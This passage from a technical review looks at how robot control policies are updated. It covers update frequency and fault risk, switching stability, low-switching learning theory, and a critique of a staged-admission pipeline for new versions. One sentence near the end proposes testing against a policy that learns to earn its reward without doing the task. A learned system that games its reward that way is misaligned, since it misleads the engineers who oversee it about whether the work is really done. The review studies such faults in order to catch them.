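Freezing the selector did not measurably lower the best success rate in the peg task. That rate averaged 55.6% over the three seeds, both with a frozen selector and with one that continued to train. The individual results with the selector that continued to train were 50.0%, 73.3% and 43.3%. With only three runs of each, a modest difference could easily go undetected.

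The comparison is also narrow. The frozen selector was a clock that ran each module in turn for 62 steps, and the trainable selector learned by copying the clock's choices, so it is not surprising that they did equally well on average. A selector that chose modules according to their chance of success might lose much more from being frozen.

The robot's behaviour also changed substantially between rounds even when the selector was frozen. Qin and colleagues gave each system the same 100 test situations after every round and measured how much its actions had changed. On their scale, the modular system with the frozen selector changed by 0.65 per round, compared with 0.31 for a single policy. This does not show that modules make behaviour less stable, because the single policy had much less training and had largely stopped making progress.

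The single policy did much better than the four modules when it had the same learning algorithm and the same total of 200,000 simulated training steps per round. Over the first eight rounds, its best success rate averaged 95.0%, compared with 3.3% for the four modules taking turns. In the initial comparison, the modular system's best success rate had averaged 55.6% and the single policy's 13.3%, but the single policy had only 20,000 steps per round, while the modules together had 200,000. The safety shield, which stopped the robot from completing any task in a separate test, was not running in these comparisons.

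The modules reached the goal less often than the single policy, but the larger gap was in holding it until the end. The modules got the peg into the hole at some point in 28.0% of episodes, compared with 68.8% for the single policy. Of those episodes, the modules kept the peg in the hole until the end in 2.3%, and the single policy did so in 73.4%.

Bad handovers explain much of that loss but probably not all. When Qin and colleagues let the first module to reach the goal keep control until the end, 32 of 56 successful insertions lasted, up from 4 of 58. Overall success rose from 3.3% to 26.7%, still far below the single policy's rate.

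None of this tests a true division of the task into phases, because every module had learned the whole task. The system's documentation described separate modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, but the researchers read the code and found that these names had no effect on training. No module had practised starting from the situations in which another module would leave the robot.

If the task were really divided among modules, the grasping module would start its training where reaching ends, be rewarded for a secure grasp, and hand over control once it had one. The selector would choose what comes next based on the state of the task. Such a system might hold the goal as well as a single policy, or better, but these results don't show whether it would.

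They also leave open whether a fault in one module affects only that module. The promotion gate in the same study rejected all twelve deliberately damaged versions, but the researchers had damaged all four modules in each one. A direct test would change only one module and measure every task that uses any of the modules. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) studies updates of this kind, but only one of its first six simulated tasks could be used to measure how a module's quality affects overall success. Every module always succeeded on the easiest task and always failed on four others. The remaining task was the same two-armed peg insertion.

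## How often to update

Each update could cause a loss of this kind in the robot. Manufacturers can choose how often to release updates. One that releases 52 a year takes this risk more often than one that releases 12, but it can also repair faults and deliver improvements sooner.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose each update has a 5% chance of carrying a serious fault that nobody has detected. If $p$ is that chance and a robot receives $n$ updates, the probability that at least one of them is faulty is

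$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Updates in a year | 5% risk per update | After new checks catch three quarters of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 12 | 46% | 14% |
| 52 | 93% | 48% |

Catching three quarters of the faults helps a great deal, but a robot updated weekly still has about an even chance of receiving a faulty update within a year.

The formula assumes that faults in different updates are independent. Real faults probably cluster, because every release comes from the same engineers and goes through the same tests. The checks can also miss the same kind of fault every time. When Qin and colleagues screened deliberately damaged candidates, one that raised the anomaly rate by 0.04 repeatedly passed, because the check reacted only to increases of 0.05 or more. For a given average risk, clustering makes both fault-free years and years with several faults more likely.

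The table also leaves out how long each fault lasts. If every release fixes the faults in the previous one, weekly updates produce 2.6 faulty releases a year on average, each in use for a week. Monthly updates produce 0.6, each in use for just over four weeks. Either way, the robot runs a faulty version for about 2.6 weeks a year.

This balance depends on noticing faults quickly. If engineers need a month to notice one, weekly releases don't remove it any sooner, and the robot could run with a fault for around 11 weeks a year. The number of faulty releases also matters more when the harm comes soon after a release, such as when a worker reaches into a space where the arm used to pause.

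### Small releases and large ones

The effect of releasing less often depends on whether the 5% risk comes from each change or from each release. Suppose engineers make 52 separate changes in a year, each with a 5% chance of a fault, and ship them in 12 monthly releases. Each release then has about a 20% chance of containing a fault, and the chance of at least one fault in the year is still 93%. Releasing less often reduces the yearly risk only if engineers use the extra time to test better, or if the act of releasing adds a risk of its own.

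Most of the risk in updating hand-written code probably comes from the edits. Retraining a policy adds a risk even when the new data are harmless, because the result depends partly on chance, as it did in the simulated peg task. A company that retrains every week runs that risk 52 times a year, however little new data it has collected.

Small releases make it easier to find the cause of a fault. If a robot starts dropping boxes after a release with 16 separate code changes, engineers can remove half of the changes, test the robot, and keep halving the set that could contain the fault until one change remains. This takes four rounds of testing, each with many trials, and it works only if a single change caused the fault and the changes don't depend on one another. If the release has only one change, no search is needed. Engineers can't remove the effect of particular training data from a finished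 network in this way, so to find out whether last week's demonstrations caused a problem, they have to train again without them.

They also have to know which version was running when the fault occurred. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots could run different versions of the policy at the same time, so the system attached the version number to every set of commands it returned to a robot.

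Small releases are harder to test. The number of trials needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so an improvement a quarter as large takes about 16 times as many trials. If engineers split one five-point improvement into four equal releases and test each to the same standard, they need about 64 times as many trials in total. Most companies would probably accept weaker evidence instead, which lets through several drops in performance that are each too small to notice.

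How fast robots produce evidence therefore limits how often a tested version can change. In the phone-packaging run, each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes, so 16 robots would make 240 attempts in an hour, roughly enough to estimate a success rate near 80% to within five percentage points. A single robot would need about 16 hours. If the 16 robots received a new version every ten minutes, each version would get at most about 40 attempts. Evidence about rare accidents takes far longer to collect, and a fleet loses some of it with each release.

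### Whether switching itself makes a robot unstable

Control engineers have studied another danger, in which changing controllers makes a machine unstable although each controller works well alone. Andersen and Hafstein (2025), in *Investigating Average Dwell-Time Constraints on Multiple Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems*, use a standard example with two controllers. Two numbers, $x$ and $y$, describe how far the machine is from where it should be, and they change as follows:

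$$\text{first controller:}\quad \dot x=-0.1x-y,\qquad \dot y=2x-0.1y$$

$$\text{second controller:}\quad \dot x=-0.1x-2y,\qquad \dot y=x-0.1y$$

Under either controller alone, the machine oscillates with shrinking swings until it comes to rest. But the first controller turns an error in $x$ into a larger error in $y$, and the second turns an error in $y$ into a larger error in $x$. Suppose the machine starts with $x=1$ and $y=0$. After 1.11 seconds under the first controller, $x$ is zero and $y$ is 1.27. If the second controller then takes over, $y$ is zero after another 1.11 seconds and $x$ has a size of 1.60. If the controllers keep switching every 1.11 seconds, the error grows by 27% between switches.

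Waiting longer between switches prevents this. To find out how long is enough, engineers give each controller an energy function, a number that is zero when the machine is at its target and falls steadily while that controller is in charge. Suppose each controller shrinks its own energy function $V$ at a rate of at least $\lambda$. At a switch, the state of the machine stays the same but the new controller's function replaces the old one, and the value may jump by a factor of at most $\mu$. After a time $t$ with $N$ switches,

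$$V(t)\le \mu^{N}e^{-\lambda t}\,V(0)$$

An average dwell time of $\tau$ means that $N$ is at most $N_0+t/\tau$, where the constant $N_0$ allows an occasional burst of quick switches. Substituting this gives

$$V(t)\le \mu^{N_0}\,e^{-(\lambda-\ln\mu/\tau)\,t}\,V(0)$$

The exponent is negative, and the energy dies away, whenever

$$\tau>\frac{\ln\mu}{\lambda}$$

*Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) proves that, under mild conditions, switching among a family of stable linear systems is stable if the average time between switches is long enough. It extends the result to some nonlinear systems. Andersen and Hafstein state the explicit condition, which requires switches to be more than 2.8 seconds apart on average when $\mu=4$ and $\lambda=0.5$ per second.

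In the example with two controllers, the energy functions $2x^2+y^2$ and $x^2+2y^2$ give $\lambda=0.2$ and $\mu=2$, so the limit is 3.47 seconds. This is close to exact, since badly timed switches 3.33 seconds apart still make the error grow by about 1% each time. For other systems, poorly chosen energy functions can make the limit much longer than necessary. In another of Andersen and Hafstein's examples, quadratic functions gave a limit of 1.15 seconds, but a more flexible kind of function proved the system stable however fast it switched.

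This kind of instability is no reason to avoid weekly releases, because a week is more than 200,000 times as long as 2.8 seconds. Even *SOP*, which sends new weights to its robots within seconds to tens of seconds, installs them only at safe points, such as the end of an attempt.

The theorem matters more for a program that changes controllers while the robot is moving. A planner may call a new skill every few seconds, and an automatic monitor might switch repeatedly between a new version and the old one. Hespanha and Morse analyse a supervisor that avoids rapid switching by changing controllers only when another one's error score is better by a fixed margin. Tests with evenly spaced switches may not be enough for programs like these. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) shows that a minimum time between switches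 that is safe when every interval meets it may not be safe when the intervals meet it only on average.

The larger limitation is that the theorem assumes every controller is stable on its own. Engineers don't know whether a new version is stable when they install it, and if it isn't, one switch to it is enough to cause a failure. Engineers also rarely have an energy function for a large learned policy, and coming to rest at a target is only a small part of packing a phone box.

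### How few changes learning needs

Learning theory gives the smallest number of policy changes with which a robot could still learn well. In the usual model, a program attempts a task $K$ times, with $H$ steps per attempt, for a total of $T=KH$ steps. At each step, the world is in one of $S$ states and the program chooses one of $A$ actions. The program's regret is the total reward it loses compared with using the best policy from the start. A good algorithm keeps regret roughly proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

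*Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2019) achieves this with two copies of the program's estimates of how good each action is. The program revises one copy after every attempt but chooses its actions from the other, which it refreshes less and less often. After an initial period of constant refreshing, it waits until the number of times it has tried an action in a given state has grown by a fixed percentage. If it waited for the number to double, a thousand tries would need about 10 refreshes and a million about 20. The proof uses a much smaller percentage, about 0.45% for attempts of ten steps, which means roughly 500 refreshes for every tenfold increase in tries.

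*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number further by using stages whose lengths are fixed in advance. In each stage, the program explores, estimates the value of every policy still under consideration, and discards those the data show to be worse. Later stages are longer because telling good policies apart takes more data. With a million attempts, there are four stages of about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 579,000 attempts.

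| | Policy changes | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | $H^3SA\log(K/A)$ | $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ |
| Qiao and colleagues, staged elimination | $HSA\log\log T$ | $\sqrt{H^4S^2AT}$ |
| Qiao and colleagues, exploring first | $HSA$ | $H^{4/3}S^{2/3}A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |

These formulas leave out constant factors, and the regret column also leaves out logarithms. Bai and colleagues count every state and step where the chosen action changes, while Qiao and colleagues count each new policy as one change. Qiao and colleagues also prove that their staged method is close to the best possible. Any algorithm with regret proportional to $\sqrt T$ needs on the order of $HSA\log\log T$ changes in the worst case, and even one that only brings the average loss to zero in the long run needs on the order of $HSA$.

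The $\log\log T$ term is small, about 2.4 for 100,000 steps, but $HSA$ is very large for a robot. An arm with seven joints, each divided into ten positions, has ten million states, not counting the objects on the table. With $H = 100$ steps and $A = 10$ actions, $HSA$ is ten billion, which is too large for a manufacturer to use in planning releases.

The assumptions fit a real robot badly in other ways. The theory assumes the world is the same on every attempt, but gearboxes wear and people move furniture. Unlike a pretrained policy, the program starts without any skill, and it has to explore widely, which on a real robot would include dropping things and hitting people. The theory would count an injury only as lost reward. A method that very rarely changes its policy can still choose dangerous ones.

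Both methods change policy often at first, then wait for increasingly large amounts of new data, because a small addition to a large dataset seldom changes which policy is best. A manufacturer could still use this idea by tying retraining to the amount of new data rather than to the calendar. If the robot's surroundings change, old data become less useful, and the waits should shorten again.

Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) model robot learning more closely in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*. They count how many different policies a learner has to run to collect its data, and call a method deployment-efficient if the number is low. Their own method collects a large batch of data with one policy and trains several networks to predict how the robot will move. It then uses those predictions to improve a copy of the current policy, in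 limited steps so that the copy doesn't move too far from what the data cover.

On four simulated walking and running robots, this method learned from scratch with 5 to 10 deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 recorded steps each. SAC, a standard method that changes its policy after every recorded step, needed 100,000 to 500,000 deployments. With that many deployments, SAC learned more from the same amount of data, but SAC and several other methods often made little progress when Matsushima and colleagues limited them to the same few deployments as this method.

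The simulated robots began with random movements and could fall thousands of times without damage, so the numbers don't transfer to a robot in a warehouse. However, the paper's bound on how far a new policy can depart from the old one grows with the number of training steps between deployments. A manufacturer that trains for a long time between releases may therefore install a larger change in behaviour, based on predictions that nobody has checked against the robot.

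### Experiments that change the frequency

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared update frequencies, such as weekly and monthly, on robots in long-term service. Qin and colleagues gave every condition in their upgrade experiment one candidate per round, so the results don't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of the checks. Wang and colleagues periodically sent refreshed checkpoints to their fleet, but they mainly compared training methods.

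*Learning from Fleet Experience* provides the nearest direct test. It compared three update intervals, and updating every 500 training steps gave the best result while updating every 100 gave the worst. The gap between those two is unlikely to be due to chance in testing, since a simple test on 120 trials each gives a p-value of about 0.02. However, the trials don't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated. *SOP* used different training methods and got good results with new weights every 25 steps, so no interval is likely to be best for every system. Both studies involved hours of supervised practice, in which an operator can stop a bad version within minutes.

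*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a robot system that decides when to update its own policy. It retrains the policy only when its record of attempts suggests a need, and keeps the new version only if it passes a check. On three physical tasks, the researchers compared it with a system that had the same tools and memory but a frozen policy. Each task had 50 attempts for learning and 20 separate tests.

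On one task the system retrained after 30 attempts and kept the new policy, which succeeded in 70% of tests, compared with 35% for the frozen policy. On a second task it also retrained after 30 attempts, but the new policy failed the check, so the system went back to the old one and succeeded in 40% of tests, the same as the frozen policy. On the third task the system never retrained, and both success rates were again 40%. When the researchers forced an update on that task and skipped the check, the success rate was 20%.

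With 20 tests each, these are differences of seven and four successes. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the first, and the second could easily be chance. The experiment still suggests that it is sensible to update only when there is a reason to and a candidate has passed, rather than on a fixed schedule.

### Choosing an interval

A manufacturer that does want a schedule can compare the cost of a release with the cost of waiting. Suppose each week of development produces an improvement that would prevent $g$ failures in every later week. With $T$ weeks between releases, the robots run on average $T/2$ weeks behind the best version available, so the delay costs $gT/2$ failures a week. If testing, installation and the risk of a bad update together cost as much as $c$ failures per release, the total weekly cost is

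$$C(T)=\frac{c}{T}+\frac{gT}{2}$$

which is lowest when $T=\sqrt{2c/g}$.

For example, if $c=16$ and $g=2$, the best interval is four weeks, which results in 8 failures a week. Weekly releases would result in 17 a week and quarterly ones about 14. The failure rate changes little near the best interval, so a manufacturer doesn't need precise figures. Releasing every three or five weeks results in less than 5% more failures than releasing every four.

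The interval between updates should change as the controller matures. When improvement slows from $g=2$ to $g=0.5$, the best interval doubles from four weeks to eight. If improvement stays at $g=2$ but automated tests and quick rollback cut the cost of a release from 16 to 4, the best interval falls from four weeks to two. Better safeguards can therefore justify more frequent updates, although a manufacturer that updates more often loses some of the added safety.

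The formula treats all changes alike and measures harm in ordinary failures, so it is a poor guide when someone could get hurt. Mammotion's fix for mowers that crossed their boundary was worth releasing as soon as it passed its tests. A new checkpoint that makes the same mower slightly faster can wait for the next scheduled release.

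## Staged admission: checking a new version before it takes control

A faulty version does the least harm if engineers find the fault before that version moves the robot, and staged admission is a way to do that. Qin and colleagues designed a pipeline with seven stages: registration, compatibility validation, a sandbox, a shadow run, activation, monitoring and rollback. They compared it in simulation with static deployment and immediate replacement.

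### A better grasp with a hidden fault

One of their examples is a skill module for grasping, where version 1.2 is the current version. Version 1.3 grasps faster and succeeds more often, but it closes the gripper with 40% more force and omits the old version's check that the gripper is aligned with the object.

The higher force is still below the robot's hard limit and the alignment step was optional, so software that checks one action at a time allows every movement. But over many grasps, the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18% because the force often comes close to the limit. The rollback procedure also relied on the alignment step, so the robot may be unable to return safely to version 1.2 after a failed grasp.

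A team that watched only speed and success would probably install version 1.3. Qin and colleagues use the example to explain why limits on single actions are not enough, because these faults appear only when someone compares the two versions over many attempts. A monitor could detect the extra anomalies after installation, but by then the robot would already have been squeezing customers' goods too hard.

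During the first stage, registration, the candidate cannot control the motors. Engineers enter version 1.3 in a registry along with its origin, the software it depends on, the permissions it needs and an estimate of its risk. The robot's planner can call only versions that the registry lists as active. The registry keeps earlier versions so that the robot can go back to them.

### The four compatibility checks

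Compatibility validation asks whether the candidate fits the rest of the robot's software. It has four parts.

The interface check needs no trial runs because it only compares the two versions' manifests, which are files that list each version's inputs, its outputs and the conditions that must hold before it starts. If the planner sends only an object's position and the candidate also needs its weight, the planner can't use the candidate without changes.

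The policy check concerns the robot's operating rules, not learned controllers, which are also called policies. It looks for new permissions, such as direct motor access for a skill that previously sent its commands through a safety layer. It also measures coverage, the share of the candidate's possible modes of operation that at least one rule constrains. Coverage must exceed a set threshold, and every high-risk mode must have at least one rule.

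For the behaviour check, the software runs the candidate and records six averages: success rate, time taken, retries, rule violations, anomalies and how often recovery was needed. It then calculates how far each differs from the incumbent's. A candidate is suspicious if it succeeds more often than the incumbent but has much worse safety figures, as version 1.3 does. This check needs trial data from the sandbox or the shadow run, so the second stage can't be entirely finished before the later ones begin.

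The recovery check tests whether the robot could recover if the candidate failed. The old version must still load, a fallback skill must be available, the robot must be able to stop safely, and the monitor must be able to detect the failure. Version 1.3 does badly on this check because it no longer performs the step that rollback relied on. Making recovery a condition of admission is probably one of the more useful ideas in the design, because engineers often think about recovery only after something has gone wrong.

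A fixed rule combines the four results. The software goes down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

| Result | What happens to the candidate |
|---|---|
| Interface incompatible | Rejection |
| Policy incompatible | Rejection |
| Policy needs approval | Review by a person |
| Behaviour incompatible | Sandbox only |
| Recovery incompatible | Sandbox or review |
| Behaviour doubtful or recovery fragile | Shadow run |
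| None of these | Eligible for activation |

Under this rule, a higher success rate can't make up for a missing safeguard, which an average score could hide. In the researchers' tests, candidates that requested forbidden permissions had a composite score of 0.957, close to the 0.961 and 0.963 of candidates with only slight faults.

Version 1.3 stays in the sandbox if the behaviour check finds it incompatible, and engineers can study it there and perhaps restore the alignment step. The paper is less consistent about candidates with fragile recovery. The rule above sends them to a shadow run, but another passage lets them take control as long as rollback is ready, which would mean relying on rollback that is itself in doubt.

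### What sandbox and shadow runs can show

The candidate runs in the sandbox, isolated from the working robot. It does standard tasks first under normal conditions, then with sensor noise, delays and missing tools. Version 1.3 might do well with clean sensor readings but miss the object when noise shifts its apparent position, because it no longer checks its alignment before closing the gripper.

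In the shadow run, software compares the candidate's outputs with the incumbent's and records anomalies and any commands that would break a rule. Qin and colleagues found that some candidates that looked acceptable in the sandbox retried more often with realistic sensor timing, or proposed movements closer to the limits.

The main weakness of a shadow run is that the candidate's commands never change the scene. Suppose the incumbent reaches for a box from the right and the candidate would reach from the left. At the next step, the camera shows the arm on the right, where the candidate would never have put it, and the candidate computes its next command from that image. The logged sequence of commands is therefore not the one the candidate would have produced if it had been in control.

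A shadow run, in which the candidate computes commands but the incumbent controls the robot, hides errors that build up over time. Suppose one in 100 of the candidate's commands is bad enough to take the robot's arm off course. In the shadow run, the two versions still agree 99% of the time, because the incumbent keeps the arm on course. If the candidate had control, the arm would go off course at least once in 63% of 100-step movements, and the candidate would then face situations that the shadow run never included.

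The log also can't show whether a box would crumple under version 1.3's stronger grip. Comparing the new version's actions with the logged ones can raise false alarms too, since reaching from the left may work just as well as reaching from the right.

A simulator can fill part of the gap by showing some effects of the candidate's commands, such as how they move a box. Qin and colleagues describe running the shadow version in a parallel simulator. But the simulated scene stops matching the live camera images as soon as the two versions act differently. Engineers could reset the simulation to the real scene every few seconds, but this would also cut off errors that develop slowly before they became visible.

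A shadow run is therefore better at finding reasons to reject a candidate than at proving it safe. An order for a forbidden movement reveals a problem, but a candidate may agree with the incumbent for a week and still fail once it is in control.

### Activation depends on where the robot works

A candidate that passes the shadow run can take control, but the conditions depend on the setting. Qin and colleagues define three profiles: simulation, a real robot under strict limits, and a workspace shared with people. The same candidate might take control without restriction in simulation, run on a real robot only under extra conditions, and be refused in the shared workspace. In that workspace, a person has to approve higher-risk activations.

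Activation is provisional. In the sixth stage, a monitor compares the new version's behaviour with what engineers expected from the tests, and it can let the version continue, restrict it, call a person or trigger a rollback. The seventh stage restores the old version if necessary and records what happened. Restoration worked in 79.8% of simulated rollbacks. A version removed from control can return to the sandbox or stay active only in lower-risk settings.

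### The three-way experiment

Qin and colleagues tested the pipeline on a simulated robot with three skills: grasping, aligning and placing. They constructed the candidates so that they would know which were faulty. Each skill had six good candidates, which for example coped better with noise or needed fewer retries, and eight faulty ones, making 18 good and 24 faulty in total.

In each round, the robot did a set of tasks, the researchers supplied a candidate for one skill, and the robot then did a new set of randomised tasks. The results come from 15 seeds with six rounds each, although the description of the method gives five seeds and eight rounds.

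| Final round | Static deployment | Immediate replacement | Staged admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5 ± 2.8% | 72.9 ± 11.9% | 67.4 ± 5.4% |
| Unsafe activation | 0% | 60.0 ± 49.0% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2 ± 2.2% | 28.2 ± 25.8% | 9.4 ± 4.6% |

Figures after the ± sign are standard deviations across seeds. Unsafe activation is the share of installed candidates that led to unsafe behaviour, and policy violations include near-violations of the operating rules. Staged admission did much better than immediate replacement on both safety measures, unsafe activation (p = 0.003) and policy violations (p = 0.016).

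The 60% figure is weak evidence of how often real updates are unsafe. Its standard deviation of 49 points is consistent with nine runs at 100% and six at 0%, which would happen if each of the 15 runs installed one candidate in the last round and nine of those candidates were unsafe. The researchers made 24 of the 42 candidates (57%) faulty, and immediate replacement installs every candidate it receives, so one would expect a figure near 60%.

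Under immediate replacement, the rate of unsafe activation reached 100% in the fourth round and was lower by the last. Qin and colleagues also describe this as escalation from round to round, but it looks more like variation in which candidates arrived than a steady decline in safety.

A rate of zero doesn't mean the robot always behaved safely. The robot broke or nearly broke an operating rule in about a tenth of episodes with static deployment, which installed nothing, and about as often with staged admission.

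### How much improvement survived

In Qin and colleagues' results, immediate replacement raised task success by 7.4 points over static deployment, while staged admission raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. These results don't support their claim that staged admission "preserves most of the upgrade benefit".

Qin and colleagues report success rates of 67.4% for staged admission and 72.9% for immediate replacement, a 5.5-point gap with a p-value of 0.094. Static deployment, which makes no updates, reached 65.5%. That is 1.9 points below staged admission, and they report no test of this difference.

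Treating the runs as independent, a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a range for the effect of staged admission from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 5.3. The experiment is therefore compatible with no improvement, and also with a gain close to that of immediate replacement, whose own gain is uncertain. A test that paired the runs by seed could be more precise.

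Qin and colleagues accept that staged admission probably does lower success, and estimate that they would need 25 to 30 seeds to confirm a gap of this size. They consider losing 5.5 points of success worthwhile for a 60-point fall in unsafe activation, which seems right if an unsafe version could injure someone. However, static deployment also had no unsafe activations, so the case for staged admission over leaving the robot alone rests on its 1.9-point advantage, at least until the surroundings change enough for a fixed controller to get worse.

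Another test suggests what happened to the improvement. Qin and colleagues ran the candidates through the pipeline under each of the three profiles and reported "FAR" figures of 54.4%, 58.9% and 64.4%. They define FAR as the false accept rate, the share of faulty candidates that the pipeline installs. By that definition, the pipeline would have installed most of the faulty candidates under every profile.

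But the paper's text describes these figures as rejections, and the counts support that reading. The percentages equal 49, 53 and 58 out of 90, which is the total number of good candidates in five seeds, at 18 per seed. None of them matches a whole number out of 120, the total number of faulty candidates in those seeds. The pipeline apparently rejected more than half of the good updates.

This could explain the small gain in the main experiment. If candidates arrived in the same mix, each run of six rounds included about 2.6 good candidates on average. If the pipeline refused 54% to 64% of those, only about one per run would have reached the robot.

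When faults are rarer, a pipeline rejects more good updates for each faulty one it stops. Suppose a company produces 100 candidates, of which five are faulty. A pipeline that rejects 54.4% of the good candidates turns away about 52 of them to keep out at most five faulty ones. Engineers can revise and resubmit a rejected candidate, so the improvement may not be lost, but robots in service would still have to wait for it.

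### Which faults the checks caught

In the earlier screening test, by contrast, the compatibility checks accepted all 18 good updates and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty candidates. They caught every candidate with an altered interface, extra permissions or clearly worse behaviour, but missed all six with only slight faults. One of the missed faults lowered a recovery-readiness score from 0.82 to 0.76, which was within the range the recovery check tolerated.

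The test is smaller than the 42 candidates suggest, because each skill received the same set of changes and the scores were identical for grasping, aligning and placing. The test covered only eight distinct kinds of fault, and the checks caught six of them. Repeating it with five seeds did not change the results, so the repetitions add little evidence.

The good candidates were also very easy to recognise, because all of them scored 0.99 or 1.00 on every check. A real improvement can change a robot's behaviour much more. The fine-tuning in *FORCE*, for example, cut the number of steps per task by about two thirds. A check that compares a candidate's behaviour with the incumbent's would have to distinguish an improvement that large from a dangerous change, and the screening test included no case that hard.

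This also limits what the researchers' test of different thresholds can show. With thresholds 10% stricter, the checks blocked all 24 faulty candidates and still accepted every good one. With thresholds 10% looser, they blocked only 37.5% of the faulty candidates. If the candidates were less clear-cut, the stricter thresholds would probably reject more good versions.

Unsafe activation stayed at zero even with the loose thresholds. Either the later stages caught every fault the checks missed, or some of those faults never led to behaviour that counted as unsafe.

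Qin and colleagues acknowledge that planted faults can make a design look better than it is, since they defined each check so that it could be tested against a matching kind of fault. They point out that the slight faults came close to the thresholds and that a quarter got past the checks. This shows that the test was not trivial, but the same people still chose both the faults and the checks. The researchers agree that a stronger test would use faults that arise during real training, such as a policy that learns to earn its reward without doing the task.

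Even the grasping example lacks a clear counterpart in the test. Qin and colleagues write that six faulty candidates followed its pattern, but the scores they list show no marked fall in recovery. The lowest recovery score was 0.97, far above the 0.80 threshold, so the recovery check doesn't appear to have rejected anything.

### What each stage contributed

The sandbox and the shadow run found different problems. For each seed, the sandbox detected policy-related drift 24 times, stalled movements 18 times and weaker recovery 6 times, but it missed every unstable retry. The shadow run made the other 40% of detections.

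The two stages made about 80 detections per seed from only 42 candidates, so the figures count events, and one candidate could cause several. The shadow run might also have flagged faulty candidates that the sandbox had already caught. The 40% figure therefore does not mean that 40% of bad candidates would have passed the sandbox. To measure how much the shadow run adds, engineers would have to count the faulty candidates that only it caught and the good ones it wrongly flagged.

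Qin and colleagues estimated the contribution of each stage by removing it from the pipeline:

| Version of the pipeline | Faults caught | Faults let through | Unsafe activation | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 67.7% |
| No recovery check | 70.8% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 67.5% |
| No shadow run | 66.7% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 67.2% |
| No monitoring | 62.5% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 66.8% |
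| No sandbox | 58.3% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 66.5% |
| No rollback | 75.0% | 0% | 8.3% | 66.2% |
| Static checks only | 50.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 65.8% |
| Immediate replacement | 0% | 100% | 40.0% | 72.9% |

Only the first and last rows come from complete experiments, with five seeds each. For the six rows between them, the researchers used records of the complete pipeline to calculate what would have happened. They mention rerunning two of these versions, but elsewhere leave such reruns to future work.

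The calculation assumes that each stage contributes separately. In a real pipeline, removing the sandbox would send more faulty candidates to the shadow run, which might catch some of them, so the calculated row could overstate the harm. The row could also understate the harm, because the behaviour check uses data from the sandbox.

The table has other problems. In every row except the last, the shares of faults caught and let through add up to 75%, although by the paper's definitions every faulty candidate should be in one group or the other. The missing quarter matches the six slight faults. Qin and colleagues say that later stages caught those six, but then the complete pipeline should have caught 100%.

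The row without a recovery check is also hard to explain, because it shows fewer faults caught even though no candidate in the list of scores came close to failing that check. The text also describes losing monitoring as more damaging than losing the sandbox, but the figures show the reverse on five of six measures, all except rollback success.

Several stages could still plausibly catch more problems than a single stage would, because an altered interface is visible before the robot moves, while a tendency to retry may appear only with live inputs. But a manufacturer can't use these figures to decide which stage to pay for first.

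### Whether the tests simulated physics

A more basic concern is that the reported run times seem inconsistent. Qin and colleagues say that evaluating a candidate takes two to five seconds in their test system, which is built on PyBullet, a program that simulates physical movement and contact. At two seconds each, 42 candidates would take 84 seconds, but a table in the same paper gives 89 milliseconds for a whole seed, more than 900 times faster.

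One explanation is that the table covers only the decision-making software, not the simulation. Another is that some of the experiments never simulated the arm's movements and instead drew results from success and anomaly rates chosen in advance for each candidate. Grasping and placing involve different kinds of contact, so the identical scores for the three skills fit the second explanation, though they don't prove it.

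If the researchers set the rates in advance, they tested whether the pipeline sorts candidates correctly when it has reliable information about them. With a real robot, much of the difficulty is getting that information from a limited number of trials. The code and logs are public, so other researchers can check whether the rates were set in advance.

Independent checks would also be valuable because the paper is the fourth of seven in the AEROS Project, a research programme by largely the same group. The project's website lists all seven as under review. The pipeline uses monitoring and recovery software from an earlier paper in the series, and the seventh paper is a benchmark that measures upgrade safety, among other things. The group does correct itself. A companion paper later found that a safety shield stopped the robot from completing any task.

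### Real robots and end-to-end policies

Qin and colleagues call the lack of real-robot tests a significant limitation. They chose simulation because it let them plant known faults and repeat the experiment many times, which would have been expensive with hardware. They expect delays and rollback to cause problems on physical robots. Delays could change how a candidate behaves, and rollback, which in PyBullet only requires restoring an earlier state, might have to move an arm to a safe position while it is touching something. They propose a pilot with one skill and two or three candidates.

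They also consider whether manufacturers could use existing tools for updating web services, which can already handle much of the registration, activation and rollback. The checks and simulations have to be specific to the robot, because ordinary signals such as response time and error rate would make version 1.3 look like an improvement. That is a fair point about default settings, but an engineer could add the anomaly rate to an existing monitoring tool without building all seven stages.

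The objection they take most seriously is that end-to-end policies may replace separate skill modules, leaving no modules to check. They reply that many robots still use modules and that mixed designs are increasingly common. They also argue that a new checkpoint of an end-to-end policy can go through the same four checks.

For a large neural network, the interface check would become easy, because a new checkpoint usually takes in the same images and returns the same kinds of command. The policy check would become much harder, because it measures the share of operating modes that the rules cover, and nobody can list the network's operating modes.

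The behaviour check still works for an end-to-end policy, but it needs many more trials than for a single module. If a robot does 20 tasks and engineers want 50 attempts at each, they need 1,000 attempts to check a new policy. For a new grasping module, they could begin with the tasks that involve grasping.

Rejecting an update may also discard more improvement when a single policy handles every task. Suppose retraining improves 19 tasks but makes the robot drop glasses in the twentieth. Engineers would have to install the new policy despite this fault, give up all 19 improvements, or train again. If each task had its own module, they could install the 19 improved modules and reject the other one.

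## Deciding whether a new version is better

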